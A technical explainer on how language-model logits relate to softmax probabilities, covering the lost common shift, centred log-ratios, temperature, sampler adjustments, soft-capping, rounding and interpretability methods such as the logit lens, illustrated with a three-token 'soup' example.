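# Recovering a language model's logits from its output probabilities, and what softmax hides

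## Logits, probabilities and the constant that softmax removes

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every piece that could come next, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. People who run a model on their own machines can read its logits directly. Everyone else depends on what the operator's interface returns, which may be all the probabilities, the probabilities of a few likely candidates, or only the text. Working back from probabilities to logits is mostly simple algebra, but it can't recover a constant added to every logit, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

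### From text to logits

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Vocabularies are large. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) lists 50,304 tokens for the small model Pythia-70M and 128,256 for Llama 3 70B.

At each position in a text, the model, nearly always a transformer, condenses the preceding text (the context) into a series of lists of numbers. The last list before the output is the final hidden state, h. It has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 8,192 in Llama 3 70B, far fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

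The output matrix W turns this short list into a long one. W is also called the unembedding, the output head or the softmax matrix. It has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and each row is as long as h. To score a token, the model multiplies each entry of that token's row by the matching entry of h and adds up the products. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) defines a logit as this sum. The vector of logits for the whole vocabulary is z = Wh.

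A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. (In statistics the same word means the log-odds of a probability, log(p/(1 − p)), which is a different quantity. Here a logit is always the score.)

Suppose a toy model with only three possible output tokens has read "The soup is too" and gives "hot" a logit of 5, "salty" a logit of 3 and "cold" a logit of 1.

### Softmax and the normaliser

Softmax works in two steps. It takes the exponential of every logit, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the total:

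pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zᵥ))

Here v is the size of the vocabulary and pᵢ is the probability of token i. In the soup example, the exponentials are about 148.41, 20.09 and 2.72, and they add up to about 171.22. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of about 0.867 for "hot", 0.117 for "salty" and 0.016 for "cold".

Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, trace the function to the work of R. Duncan Luce and its name to John Bridle. The name is a contraction of "soft" and "argmax": argmax would put all the weight on the highest score, while softmax puts most of it there and spreads the rest. With only two tokens, softmax reduces to the logistic function of the difference between their logits, so a token's log-odds, which statisticians call its logit, equal that difference. With three tokens, the log-odds no longer equal the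 difference between two logits. The log-odds of "hot", for example, are about 1.87, which is neither its score nor its lead over either of the other tokens.

Most software works with the natural logarithm of the probability, the log-probability, which interfaces often call a logprob. Taking logarithms turns the division in the formula into a subtraction:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − N, where N = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zᵥ))

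The normaliser, N, is log 171.22 in the example, or about 5.143. Subtracting it from the logits 5, 3 and 1 gives log-probabilities of −0.143, −2.143 and −4.143. Because the same N is subtracted for every token, the gaps of 2 between neighbouring logits are preserved in the log-probabilities.

Gao and Pavel show that the normaliser is at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of tokens. This maximum gap is about 1.1 for three tokens and under 11.8 for the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3 70B. So if all the logits increase together, the normaliser must increase too.

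### Why the common shift disappears, and why nothing else does

A common shift adds the same constant, c, to every logit at a given position. Each exponential then becomes exp(zᵢ + c), which equals exp(c) × exp(zᵢ). The factor exp(c) multiplies the numerator of the softmax fraction and every term of the sum in the denominator, so it cancels and the probabilities don't change. With c = 10, the soup logits become (15, 13, 11) and the normaliser becomes 15.143, but the probabilities are still 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

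That much shows that softmax loses at least one number. Whether it loses more depends on the converse: if two logit vectors give the same probabilities, must they differ by a common shift? They must, and the proof is short. *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how AI agents choose tools, includes it as a lemma. Take two logit vectors z and w with the same probabilities, and write S and R for their sums of exponentials. For every token i,

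exp(zᵢ) / S = exp(wᵢ) / R

Multiplying both sides by R and taking logarithms gives wᵢ = zᵢ + log(R/S). The last term does not depend on i, so w is z with the same constant added to every entry. For z = (5, 3, 1) and w = (15, 13, 11), R/S is e¹⁰ and the constant is 10.

Softmax therefore removes exactly one number per position. The v logits have v degrees of freedom, but the v probabilities have only v − 1 because they must sum to 1. We can still recover every difference between logits (the relative logits), since zᵢ − zⱼ = log(pᵢ/pⱼ). If we also knew one true logit, for example that "hot" scored 5, we could compute the other two.

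The loss recurs at each position separately. Yang and colleagues put this in matrix form, with one row of log-probabilities for each context and one column for each token. Adding any real number to each row, a different one for each if need be, gives all the logit matrices that could have produced those probabilities, and there are no others. A 500-token passage thus leaves 500 unknown constants, and the probabilities alone do not tie one to the next. (One way to create such a set of shifts is to add the same vector to every row of the output matrix, a change that leaves every prediction as it was.)

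Ordinary training doesn't determine the constant either. The standard training loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token, which depends on the logits only through the probabilities. *The Z-loss* (2016) points out that the gradient of this loss, which lists how fast the loss changes with each logit, sums to zero. If "hot" is the right answer in the example, the gradient is about (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016). A step against it raises the logit for "hot" and lowers the other two by the same total, so the average logit doesn't change. The loss therefore doesn't directly push the average up or down, though the average can still drift as training changes W and h.

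Programmers routinely use this invariance. The exponential of a large logit can overflow a computer's number format, so standard implementations subtract the largest logit from all of them before exponentiating, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### The geometry, and the centred log-ratio

With three tokens, a logit vector is a point in three-dimensional space. Adding the same constant to every logit moves the point along the all-ones vector, (1, 1, 1). The logit vectors that give the same probabilities therefore form a line parallel to this vector, and softmax maps the whole line to a single point. These points form a triangle, the set of all triples of positive probabilities that sum to 1. For a larger vocabulary, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional figure called a simplex.

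Several points on the soup example's line are in common use:

| Logit vector | Normaliser | What singles it out |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 5.143 | The model computed these |
| (15, 13, 11) | 15.143 | The same logits with a common shift of 10 |
| (0, −2, −4) | 0.143 | The largest entry is 0 |
| (−0.143, −2.143, −4.143) | 0 | The log-probabilities themselves |
| (2, 0, −2) | 2.143 | The entries average 0 |

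The log-probabilities in the fourth row are also valid logits, because softmax maps them back to the original probabilities. They are the point on the line where the normaliser is zero.

The last row holds the centred logits, which are the logits minus their mean over the vocabulary. They are a natural choice because anyone can compute them from the probabilities without knowing where on the line the model started. The recipe is the centred log-ratio transform, or clr, which comes from the statistics of compositional data (data such as the mineral percentages in a rock, where only the ratios between parts carry information):

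clr(p)ᵢ = log pᵢ − (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pᵥ) / v

In the example, the log-probabilities average −2.143. Subtracting that average gives (2, 0, −2), the same result as subtracting the mean logit, 3, from the original logits. The results match exactly because each log-probability is a logit minus N, so the mean log-probability is the mean logit minus N, and N cancels in the subtraction. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) carries out this calculation for the softmax inside a transformer's attention layers and warns about the choice of average. Subtracting the mean log-probability is the same as dividing each probability by their geometric mean, here 0.117, and then taking the logarithm. Dividing by the arithmetic mean, one third, would instead give logarithms of 0.956, −1.044 and −3.044, which have the right differences but still contain N.

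On centred logits, which sum to zero, softmax has an inverse, clr. Applying clr to the resulting probabilities recovers the logits, and any strictly positive probabilities can be recovered from their clr by applying softmax. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves the slightly stronger result that both maps are smooth. The probabilities must be strictly positive because zero has no logarithm. Softmax never produces a zero in exact arithmetic, but rounding and truncation can.

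The correspondence also preserves addition and scaling. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, use the fact that the simplex is a vector space under suitable definitions of these operations. Adding two probability vectors means multiplying them token by token and rescaling the result to sum to 1, and scaling a vector means raising each probability to a power and rescaling. Under these definitions softmax is a linear map, so straight lines and flat planes in logit space keep their linear structure in the simplex. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) makes the same identification for compositional data. When logits that differ by a common shift are treated as the same, the resulting space matches the plane of centred vectors.

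### Temperature

Most interfaces let the user make a model's choices more or less random through a temperature, T. The model divides every logit by T before softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zᵥ/T))

At T = 1 this is plain softmax. At T = 2 the soup logits shrink to (2.5, 1.5, 0.5), and the probabilities become more even, at about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At T = 0.5 the logits grow to (10, 6, 2), and the probability of "hot" rises to about 0.982. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1 if there is no tie, and as T grows without limit, the probabilities approach equality. Changing T doesn't change the order of the tokens. The word "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system at a given temperature is in a state with a given energy. The negative logit corresponds to the energy.

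Someone who has only the probabilities can still apply a temperature. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that log-probabilities give the same results as logits here, even though softmax has no unique inverse. Log-probabilities are logits minus N, and dividing by T turns N into N/T, which is still the same for every token and so cancels. In the example, taking the square roots of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the probabilities for T = 2.

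### Three losses that are easy to confuse

When someone reports that a model's logits "cannot be recovered", the obstacle may be the constant that softmax removes, an undisclosed temperature, or an interface that shows only part of the output. Each of these leaves different information about the logits intact.

Adding the same constant to every logit at a position leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Even exact values for all of those probabilities therefore determine only the differences between logits, not the constant. Finding the constant requires other information, such as a fact about the model's internals.

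**An unknown scale.** The scale of the logits affects the probabilities, so (5, 3, 1) and (10, 6, 2) give different results, but a reader can recover that scale only by knowing the temperature. Probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 could come from logits of (5, 3, 1) at T = 2 or from (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) at T = 1. If the temperature was 2, a reader who assumes T = 1 will compute centred logits of (1, 0, −1) instead of (2, 0, −2). The order of the tokens and the ratios between differences will still be correct ("hot" leads "salty" by as much as "salty" leads "cold"), but the differences will be half their true size. A request normally has one temperature throughout, so a single number corrects the scale at every position, whereas the common shift needs a new constant at each.

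According to its *v1 guide*, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, by default returns log-probabilities from before temperature and other adjustments. A setting switches to the adjusted values or to raw logits. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) describes the same convention for OpenAI's interface, where the log-probabilities typically correspond to T = 1 whatever temperature the user chose. These values are on the right scale for recovering relative logits, but they are not the adjusted probabilities used to draw the tokens.

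Temperature can also be estimated from the text. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) treats T as an unknown parameter and derives its most likely value from the logits at each step and the tokens the model chose. This is the temperature at which the sum of the chosen tokens' logits equals the sum expected under softmax. For example, if the chosen tokens' logits averaged 4.15 over many runs of the soup prompt, the estimate would be T = 2, because the expected average is 4.15 at T = 2 and 4.70 at T = 1. Adding the same constant to every logit at a step changes both sums equally, so log-probabilities at T = 1 work as well as logits.

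**Information that the interface withholds.** Here the operator withholds information that the model computed and softmax preserved. A top-K output shows scores only for the K most likely tokens, and text-only access shows none. If an interface reported only that "hot" has a probability of 0.867, the other two tokens could share the remaining 0.133 in any way. Logits of (5, 3, 1) would fit, and so would (5, 2.434, 2.434). These vectors differ by more than a common shift, so the reported probability does not determine the relative logits.

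OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, an API reference page, lists an option to return log-probabilities for some models but no option for raw logits. It also describes a logit bias setting, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of user-chosen tokens before the model selects one. Because the bias applies to some tokens and not others, it changes the probabilities, unlike a constant added to every logit. Repeating a query with different biases can therefore recover some of the information that a top-K output omits.

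How much the missing part matters depends on the calculation. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) needed the probabilities of six digits a model could give as a rating, but OpenAI's interface returned only the top 20 tokens, which sometimes left out a digit. The researchers gave each missing digit the lowest log-probability on the list, the highest it could have had. They then repeated the analysis with almost no probability for the missing digits. Even for the worst-affected model, GPT-4.1 Nano, their two summary scores changed by less than 0.004.

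Centred logits depend much more on unlikely tokens than probabilities do, because the mean subtracted from them weights every token equally. If the logit of "cold" were −11 instead of 1, the probability of "hot" would rise only from 0.867 to 0.881, but its centred logit would rise from 2 to 6. With a top-K output, it is safer to use the differences between the listed tokens' logits, which are exact however many other tokens are missing. In both cases here, the logit of "hot" is 2 higher than that of "salty".

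## Recovering logits from a complete probability vector

When an interface returns a probability for every token, the natural logarithms of those probabilities differ from one another exactly as the logits do. The only remaining step is to choose a constant to add to all of them. Any constant preserves the differences, but some are more convenient than others, and some spread errors more widely.

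### Choosing the constant

The easiest choice is to add no constant and keep the log-probabilities, whose log-normaliser is zero. Each value can then be computed from one token's probability alone, which helps when the values for different tokens arrive in separate responses. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses this convention for an interface that returns only the largest log-probability, because such a response doesn't include a second token to compare with the first.

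Another choice is to subtract one reference token's log-probability from all the log-probabilities, which sets the reference to zero. With "cold" as the reference, the soup example becomes (4, 2, 0). Each number is the log of the ratio between a token's probability and that of "cold", so "hot" is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as "cold". Statisticians call this the additive log-ratio transform, or alr. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) use it to turn v probabilities that must sum to 1 into v − 1 unrestricted real numbers. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that if the hidden state has D entries, D suitably chosen alr values determine it up to multiplication by an unknown D × D matrix. However, any error in the reference token's probability affects every value, so a likely token makes a better reference than a rare one.

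Centring, which sets the mean to zero, avoids singling out a token and is convenient for comparing whole vectors. It is also linear, so Finlayson and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on model signatures, centre the output matrix itself. Multiplying h by the centred matrix gives the same vector as centring the log-probabilities. But centring needs a finite value for every token in the vocabulary, because a single infinite value makes the mean infinite.

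| Convention | Soup example | How to get there from any other row |
|---|---|---|
| Normaliser zero | (−0.143, −2.143, −4.143) | Subtract the normaliser |
| "cold" at zero | (4, 2, 0) | Subtract the value for "cold" |
| Mean zero | (2, 0, −2) | Subtract the mean |

For example, the exponentials of (4, 2, 0) are 54.60, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 62.99. The logarithm of that sum is 4.143, and subtracting it from each entry of (4, 2, 0) gives the first row. None of the rows matches the model's actual logits, which are (5, 3, 1).

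### Calculations that need no constant

The choice of convention doesn't affect anything that depends only on differences between logits, such as the ranking of the tokens, the ratio between two probabilities and the effect of temperature.

Because dividing log-probabilities by T works as well as dividing logits, Mattei and Loureiro can write the result directly in terms of the probabilities. With β = 1/T,

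pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^β / (p₁^β + p₂^β + … + pᵥ^β)

A linear scaler multiplies the vector of logits by a matrix and adds a fixed vector before softmax, usually to correct a classifier's confidence. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that if such a scaler never changes which class has the top score, whatever the logits, then its matrix must be β times the identity plus a matrix whose rows are all equal, and the added vector must have equal entries. The equal rows and the added vector each add the same number to every class's score, so softmax cancels their effect and only the temperature changes the probabilities.

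Other linear scalers can give different results for logits and log-probabilities. For example, a scaler that doubles only the score of "hot" puts it 7 ahead of "salty" when applied to the logits (5, 3, 1). It puts "hot" only 1.857 ahead when applied to the log-probabilities, because it doubles the normaliser subtracted from "hot" but not from the other tokens. The normaliser varies from input to input, so no fixed correction can remove the difference.

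The temperature formula applies to one position at a time, so lowering the temperature can make a whole text less predictable. Mattei and Loureiro describe a toy model that writes two binary digits. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second digit is again 1 with probability 0.51; after a 0, it is almost certainly 0. Lowering the temperature makes each choice more predictable, but it also makes the first digit more likely to be 1, which leads to the less predictable second choice. The entropy of the pair, a measure of its unpredictability, rises from about 1.058 at T = 1/3 to about 1.077 at T = 0.1. Raising the probability of each complete text to the power β and rescaling would avoid this, but the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text.

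### Operations between the model and the reported numbers

Taking logarithms recovers the relative values that entered the last softmax, but other operations may have changed the model's logits before then. For example, the sampler in vLLM excludes forbidden tokens, adds logit biases and applies repetition penalties before it samples a token. Its default log-probabilities are computed before these steps. Values recorded afterwards include the effects of these steps, which must be reversed to recover the model's relative logits.

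| Operation | Change to the logits | What the probabilities still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | zᵢ/T | All differences, divided by T |
| Logit bias | zᵢ + bᵢ | All differences, once known biases are subtracted |
| Presence penalty | zᵢ − α for tokens already used | All differences, if α and the earlier text are known |
| Frequency penalty | zᵢ − α × (number of earlier uses) | The same |
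| Repetition penalty | zᵢ/θ if zᵢ is positive, zᵢ × θ if negative, for tokens already used | Differences between unused tokens |
| Top-k or nucleus truncation | −∞ for tokens outside the kept set | Differences within the kept set |
| Soft-capping | s·tanh(zᵢ/s) | Differences between capped values |

An unknown bias on one token looks the same as a higher logit for that token. Undoing a presence penalty α also requires knowing whether it was subtracted before or after dividing by the temperature T. The formulas in *MAGA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, subtract it after dividing, so undoing it means adding α to the scaled logit. If a program subtracts the penalty first, the amount to add is α/T.

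Truncation comes in two common forms. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. As *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) sets out for top-k, the program sets every other logit to minus infinity and applies softmax to what remains. Keeping two tokens in the soup example gives 0.881 for "hot" and 0.119 for "salty". Their logits still differ by 2, but the zero for "cold" shows only that its logit was no higher than theirs. (A top-K output is different: it leaves tokens out of the report without removing them from the distribution.)

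The repetition penalty causes more trouble because it depends on the sign of the logit, and hence on the constant that softmax removes. Suppose "hot" has already appeared and θ is 1.3. With logits of (5, 3, 1), the penalty lowers "hot" to 3.85, which is still the highest logit. With (15, 13, 11), which give the same probabilities before the penalty, it lowers "hot" to 11.54, and "salty" now has the highest logit.

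Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, measured how often this happens. He ran five models twice on 200 prompts, always taking the most likely token, with 5 added to every logit in one run and subtracted in the other. With a repetition penalty of θ = 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed between the runs. With no penalty, or with a presence penalty, none did. The percentages count every token after the two texts first differ, so they reflect how early the texts diverged more than how many separate changes the shift caused. On four of the models, the first difference typically came within ten tokens.

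So undoing the penalty requires knowing the constant as well as θ, because the penalised output depends on both. Hollows points out that a widely used Hugging Face library applies the penalty to raw logits in ordinary sampling but to log-probabilities in beam search, a method that follows several candidate texts at once. The log-probability version is reversible. It multiplies the log-probability of each used token by θ, and the only unknown afterwards is the new normaliser, which can be calculated because the original probabilities summed to 1.

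### Why a shift before soft-capping matters

Some models, including Google's Gemma 4, limit the size of their scores before softmax. They replace each entry z of Wh with s·tanh(z/s), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, so the result lies between −s and s. Scores near zero hardly change, while large positive or negative ones end up close to s or −s.

With s = 10, the cap turns the soup scores (5, 3, 1) into (4.62, 2.91, 1.00), which give probabilities of 0.828, 0.150 and 0.022. If every score starts 10 higher, the cap turns (15, 13, 11) into (9.05, 8.62, 8.00), and the probabilities are 0.500, 0.324 and 0.176. The two sets of scores would have given identical probabilities without the cap, but the shift moves all three scores onto the flatter part of the cap's curve, where a gap of 2 shrinks to about half a unit. Adding a constant after the cap still leaves the probabilities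 unchanged.

The probabilities determine the capped scores only up to an added constant, but undoing the cap requires the scores themselves. The logarithms of 0.828, 0.150 and 0.022 give gaps of 1.71 and 1.92 between the capped scores. If those scores were (4.62, 2.91, 1.00), the original gaps were 2 and 2. Capped scores of (1.71, 0, −1.92) would give the same probabilities, but the original gaps would then be 1.72 and 1.94. Recovering the original differences therefore requires knowing the constant as well as s.

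In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) compress output matrices by subtracting a multiple of the average row from every row of W and then rounding the weights. In a model without a cap, the subtraction shifts every logit by the same amount, so the predictions don't change. For Gemma 4, which caps its logits, they had to add the subtracted amount back to every score before applying the cap. Their general condition is that adding a constant to every score before an operation must never change the probabilities after it. Temperature and additive biases meet this condition, but soft-capping doesn't.

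### Rounding, underflow and zeros

Even when nothing has altered the logits, the reported probabilities have limited precision. Because the derivative of log p is 1/p, a small error dp in a probability causes an error of about dp/p in the recovered logit. The same absolute error therefore shifts the logit of an unlikely token far more. An error of 0.005 shifts the logit of "hot" by about 0.006 and that of "cold" by about 0.3.

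Rounding to two decimals turns the soup probabilities into 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The 0.87 could be anything from 0.865 to 0.875, a range of only 0.01 in the logit, but the 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, a range of log(0.025/0.015), or 0.51. Centring the logarithms of the rounded values gives (1.92, −0.06, −1.85) instead of (2, 0, −2). With three decimals, the errors fall below 0.01.

A reported zero is worse, because it has no finite logarithm. Rounded to one decimal, the probability of "cold" becomes 0.0, which shows only that it is below 0.05. That sets an upper limit on the token's logit but no lower limit. For a real model with a 128,256-token vocabulary, rounding to two decimals would leave at least 128,056 zeros, because probabilities sum to 1 and so at most 200 tokens can have a probability of 0.005 or more.

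Replacing the zeros with a small positive number makes the logarithms finite, but the centred logits then depend mainly on the number chosen. If nearly all the tokens receive 10⁻⁹, the mean log-probability is close to −20.7, and a token with a probability of 0.867 gets a centred logit of about 20.6. With 10⁻⁶, it would get about 13.7. Differences between the log-probabilities of tokens whose original probabilities were nonzero do not depend on this choice.

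Probabilities too small for a computer to represent also become zero, which is called underflow. In the common 32-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, whose natural logarithm is about −103. A token whose logit is more than about 103 below the highest therefore gets a probability of exactly zero. Low temperatures make this more likely because they widen the gaps between logits. At T = 0.03, the gap of 4 between "hot" and "cold" grows to 133. Computing the log-probability directly, as the logit minus the normaliser, avoids underflow. It also makes rounding less harmful, since an error of 0.005 in a log-probability is an error of 0.005 in the logit, however unlikely the token.

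### Probabilities that a model states in words

The same algebra applies when a model writes its probabilities as part of its answer. In *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) asked Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8×7B to classify texts and give a probability for each label. The models classified film reviews by sentiment (2 labels), texts by emotion (6 labels) and requests to a voice assistant by what the user wanted (60 labels). The researchers wanted to correct the models' confidence by temperature scaling but had no logits.

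Putting the stated probabilities into softmax as if they were logits flattens them. With two labels, stated probabilities of 1 and 0 become 0.731 and 0.269, and the soup probabilities would become 0.526, 0.249 and 0.225. Wang and colleagues therefore take logarithms first and centre them. They also tried other constants, and none of their results changed, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change softmax's output. Applying softmax afterwards also rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, which was often necessary. Only 58% of Mixtral's answers summed to 1 on the task with 60 labels, and about three quarters did on the other two tasks.

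To handle stated zeros, their code adds 10⁻⁹ to each probability. A label given 0.01 then has a log-probability of −4.6, and a label given 0.0 has a log-probability of −20.7. The size of that gap, 16, comes from the offset rather than the model. It can still affect the results, because the loss is very large when the model gives the correct label a probability of zero.

The offset may help explain why Wang and colleagues found a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy for both Claude models when they scaled the stated probabilities directly, without taking logarithms (3.3 against 4.5 percentage points for Claude 2, and 2.6 against 4.1 for Claude 3). The gap was slightly larger for Mixtral. They still reject that method because it flattens the probabilities and needs temperatures of about 0.25 to undo this. Their objection is sound if the aim is to recover relative logits, but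 the results favour the logarithm less clearly if the aim is only to match confidence to accuracy.

Stated probabilities are also coarse. Without further instructions, the models mostly used the eleven values 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. When Claude 3 was asked for two decimals on the film reviews, more than 95% of its answers moved by less than 0.2. But two predictions flipped. In both, the stated probability of a positive review fell from 0.9 to 0.15, a drop of 3.9 on the logit scale. Rounding can't explain this, since 0.15 rounds to 0.1 or 0.2. Asking for two decimals changed the predictions themselves, making one wrong and correcting the other.

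*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) separates these two sources of error in newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It has a model turn a number into a word such as "unlikely", then turn the word back into a number in a separate query. The final number can differ from the first because the model uses only a few distinct values, or because its two conversions are inconsistent. More decimals can help only with the first problem. Even perfectly consistent stated probabilities give relative logits for the labels in the answer, which may not match the scores the network computed for its tokens.

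### Checking a recovery

Applying softmax to the recovered logits should return the reported probabilities to within rounding. This catches arithmetic errors, but it can't detect whether a temperature or penalty was applied, because softmax undoes the logarithm however the probabilities were produced. The reported probabilities should also sum to about 1. Rounding three values to two decimals can make them add up to 1.01, as it does for the soup probabilities, but a total well below 1 suggests that some tokens are missing.

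Hollows's experiment suggests a test for any calculation that uses the recovered logits. We can run the calculation twice, once with 5 added to every recovered logit and once with 5 subtracted. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the calculation depends on a constant that can't be determined from the probabilities.

The most informative check uses a model with public weights, whose true logits are available. It runs the same prompts through the same software and plots each token's recovered logit against the true one. A straight line with a slope of 1 means the recovery worked, and its intercept gives the missing constant at that position. A slope of one half suggests a temperature of 2. Single tokens off the line suggest a bias or a penalty, and a curve that levels off at high logits suggests a soft cap. A flat stretch among the lowest logits usually means that zero probabilities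 were replaced with a fixed value.

The two copies of the model must have the same weights, stored at the same numerical precision. Kadav and colleagues compared output distributions using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. When they shifted the output matrices without compressing them, the divergence from the original predictions was about 10⁻⁹. Simple rounding of one model's output matrix to 4 bits, with no shift, gave a divergence of 1.23, so a mismatch of that size may come from compression rather than a faulty recovery.

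## Comparing logits across tokens, inputs and models

Even a logit read directly from the model is the sum of a part that affects the prediction and a part that softmax cancels. This matters most in interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal calculations. Researchers compare logits between tokens, prompts, layers and models, and some of these comparisons can change while every prediction stays the same.

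### Which measurements survive a common shift

The soup logits (5, 3, 1) and the shifted logits (15, 13, 11) give the same probabilities, so any measurement that differs between them depends on something other than the prediction.

| Measurement | (5, 3, 1) | (15, 13, 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "hot" minus logit of "salty" | 2 | 2 |
| Log-odds of "hot" | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Entropy | 0.441 | 0.441 |
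| KL divergence from equal probabilities | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| Logit of "hot", here also the largest logit | 5 | 15 |
| Logit of "hot" divided by logit of "salty" | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| Length of the logit vector | 5.92 | 22.69 |

Adding c to every logit changes any weighted sum of logits by c times the total of the weights. A measurement of this form is therefore unaffected only if its weights add up to zero. This is true of the difference between two logits, which has weights of 1 and −1, but not of a single logit, which has a weight of 1. It is also true of a centred logit, which is one logit minus the average of all the logits.

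Each position has its own constant, so the same test applies when we compare two prompts. We can compare how far the logit of "hot" exceeds that of "salty" in each prompt, but the raw logit of "hot" may differ between prompts only because every logit has shifted by the same amount. We can compare two models with the same vocabulary using either KL divergence or centred logits, since the constants affect neither. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues argue in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a measure of similarity between models' internal representations shouldn't change under any transformation that leaves their output distributions unchanged. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) follows this rule by centring the output matrix, and therefore the logits, before comparing models.

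Because of the constant that softmax removes, raw logits can carry information about the input that the probabilities lack. In experiments on image classifiers, *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) found that changing an image's brightness shifted the logits. Some confidence scores try to use this extra information.

### Adding one vector to every row of the output matrix

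A whole model can have a different constant at every position because of a single change to its weights. Take any vector a with as many entries as the hidden state h, and add it to every row of the output matrix W. The logit of token i was the product of its row wᵢ with h. It becomes

(wᵢ + a)·h = wᵢ·h + a·h

The extra term, a·h, depends on the input through h but is the same for every token, so softmax cancels it. Predictions stay the same on every input, except in models with soft-capping.

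Suppose the soup model's hidden state has only two numbers. It is (2, 1) for "The soup is too" and (−1, 2) for "After a night in the fridge, the soup is". The table shows the logits for both prompts, first with an output matrix W and then with a matrix W′ made by adding a = (−3, 1) to every row of W.

| Token | Row of W | "too" prompt | "fridge" prompt | Row of W′ | "too" prompt | "fridge" prompt |
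|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (2, 1) | 5 | 0 | (−1, 2) | 0 | 5 |
| salty | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | (−2, 2) | −2 | 6 |
| cold | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | (−3, 2) | −4 | 7 |

With either matrix, the probability of "hot" falls from 0.867 in the "too" prompt to 0.090 in the "fridge" prompt. Its raw logit falls from 5 to 0 with W but rises from 0 to 5 with W′. The logit of "hot" minus the logit of "salty" falls from 2 to −1 with both matrices.

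*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that if two models give the same probabilities on every input, the second model's unembedding rows equal the first's multiplied by an invertible matrix A, plus one vector shared by all rows. The proof assumes that the hidden states and the differences between rows both span the whole hidden space. The hidden states change in a way that exactly undoes A, so only the shared vector affects the logits. Recovering the constants that softmax removes therefore requires finding that vector, which the probabilities alone don't determine.

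### The logit lens

Each layer of a transformer reads the hidden state and adds something to it. Normally the model applies W only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it after earlier layers too, to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) credits the method to a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, who found that GPT-2's intermediate predictions moved fairly steadily towards its final answer. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) gives the formula for the prediction at layer l:

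p at layer l = softmax(W · Norm(hₗ))

Norm is the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size before W reads it.

According to *PatchLens* (2026), researchers usually show the results as a heatmap of layers and token positions, with the top token in each cell and its probability, its rank or the entropy. A shared vector a in W changes none of these. It does change a graph of one token's raw logit across layers, because it adds a·Norm(hₗ), which varies by layer. A rising line for "Paris" might mean only that every token's logit is rising. Plotting the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", or the centred logit of "Paris", avoids this problem.

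A reading can pass the shift test and still be inaccurate. The tuned-lens paper found that the logit lens consistently gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias lasted until the end of the network. Centring doesn't change the probabilities, so it can't remove the bias. The tuned lens reduces it by training a separate correction for each layer. *PatchLens* adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses later may never appear as a top token.

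### Direct logit attribution

The final hidden state is the sum of the outputs of the model's components, mainly attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLPs, which process each position separately. Multiplying this sum by W is the same as multiplying each output by W and adding the results, so every logit is a sum of contributions, one from each component. Researchers call splitting logits this way direct logit attribution.

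The final normalisation complicates the sum, because its scaling factor depends on all the components together. *further comments*, notes from the developers of TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, suggests treating this factor as a constant, but warns that this is less safe for components that make up a large share of the hidden state.

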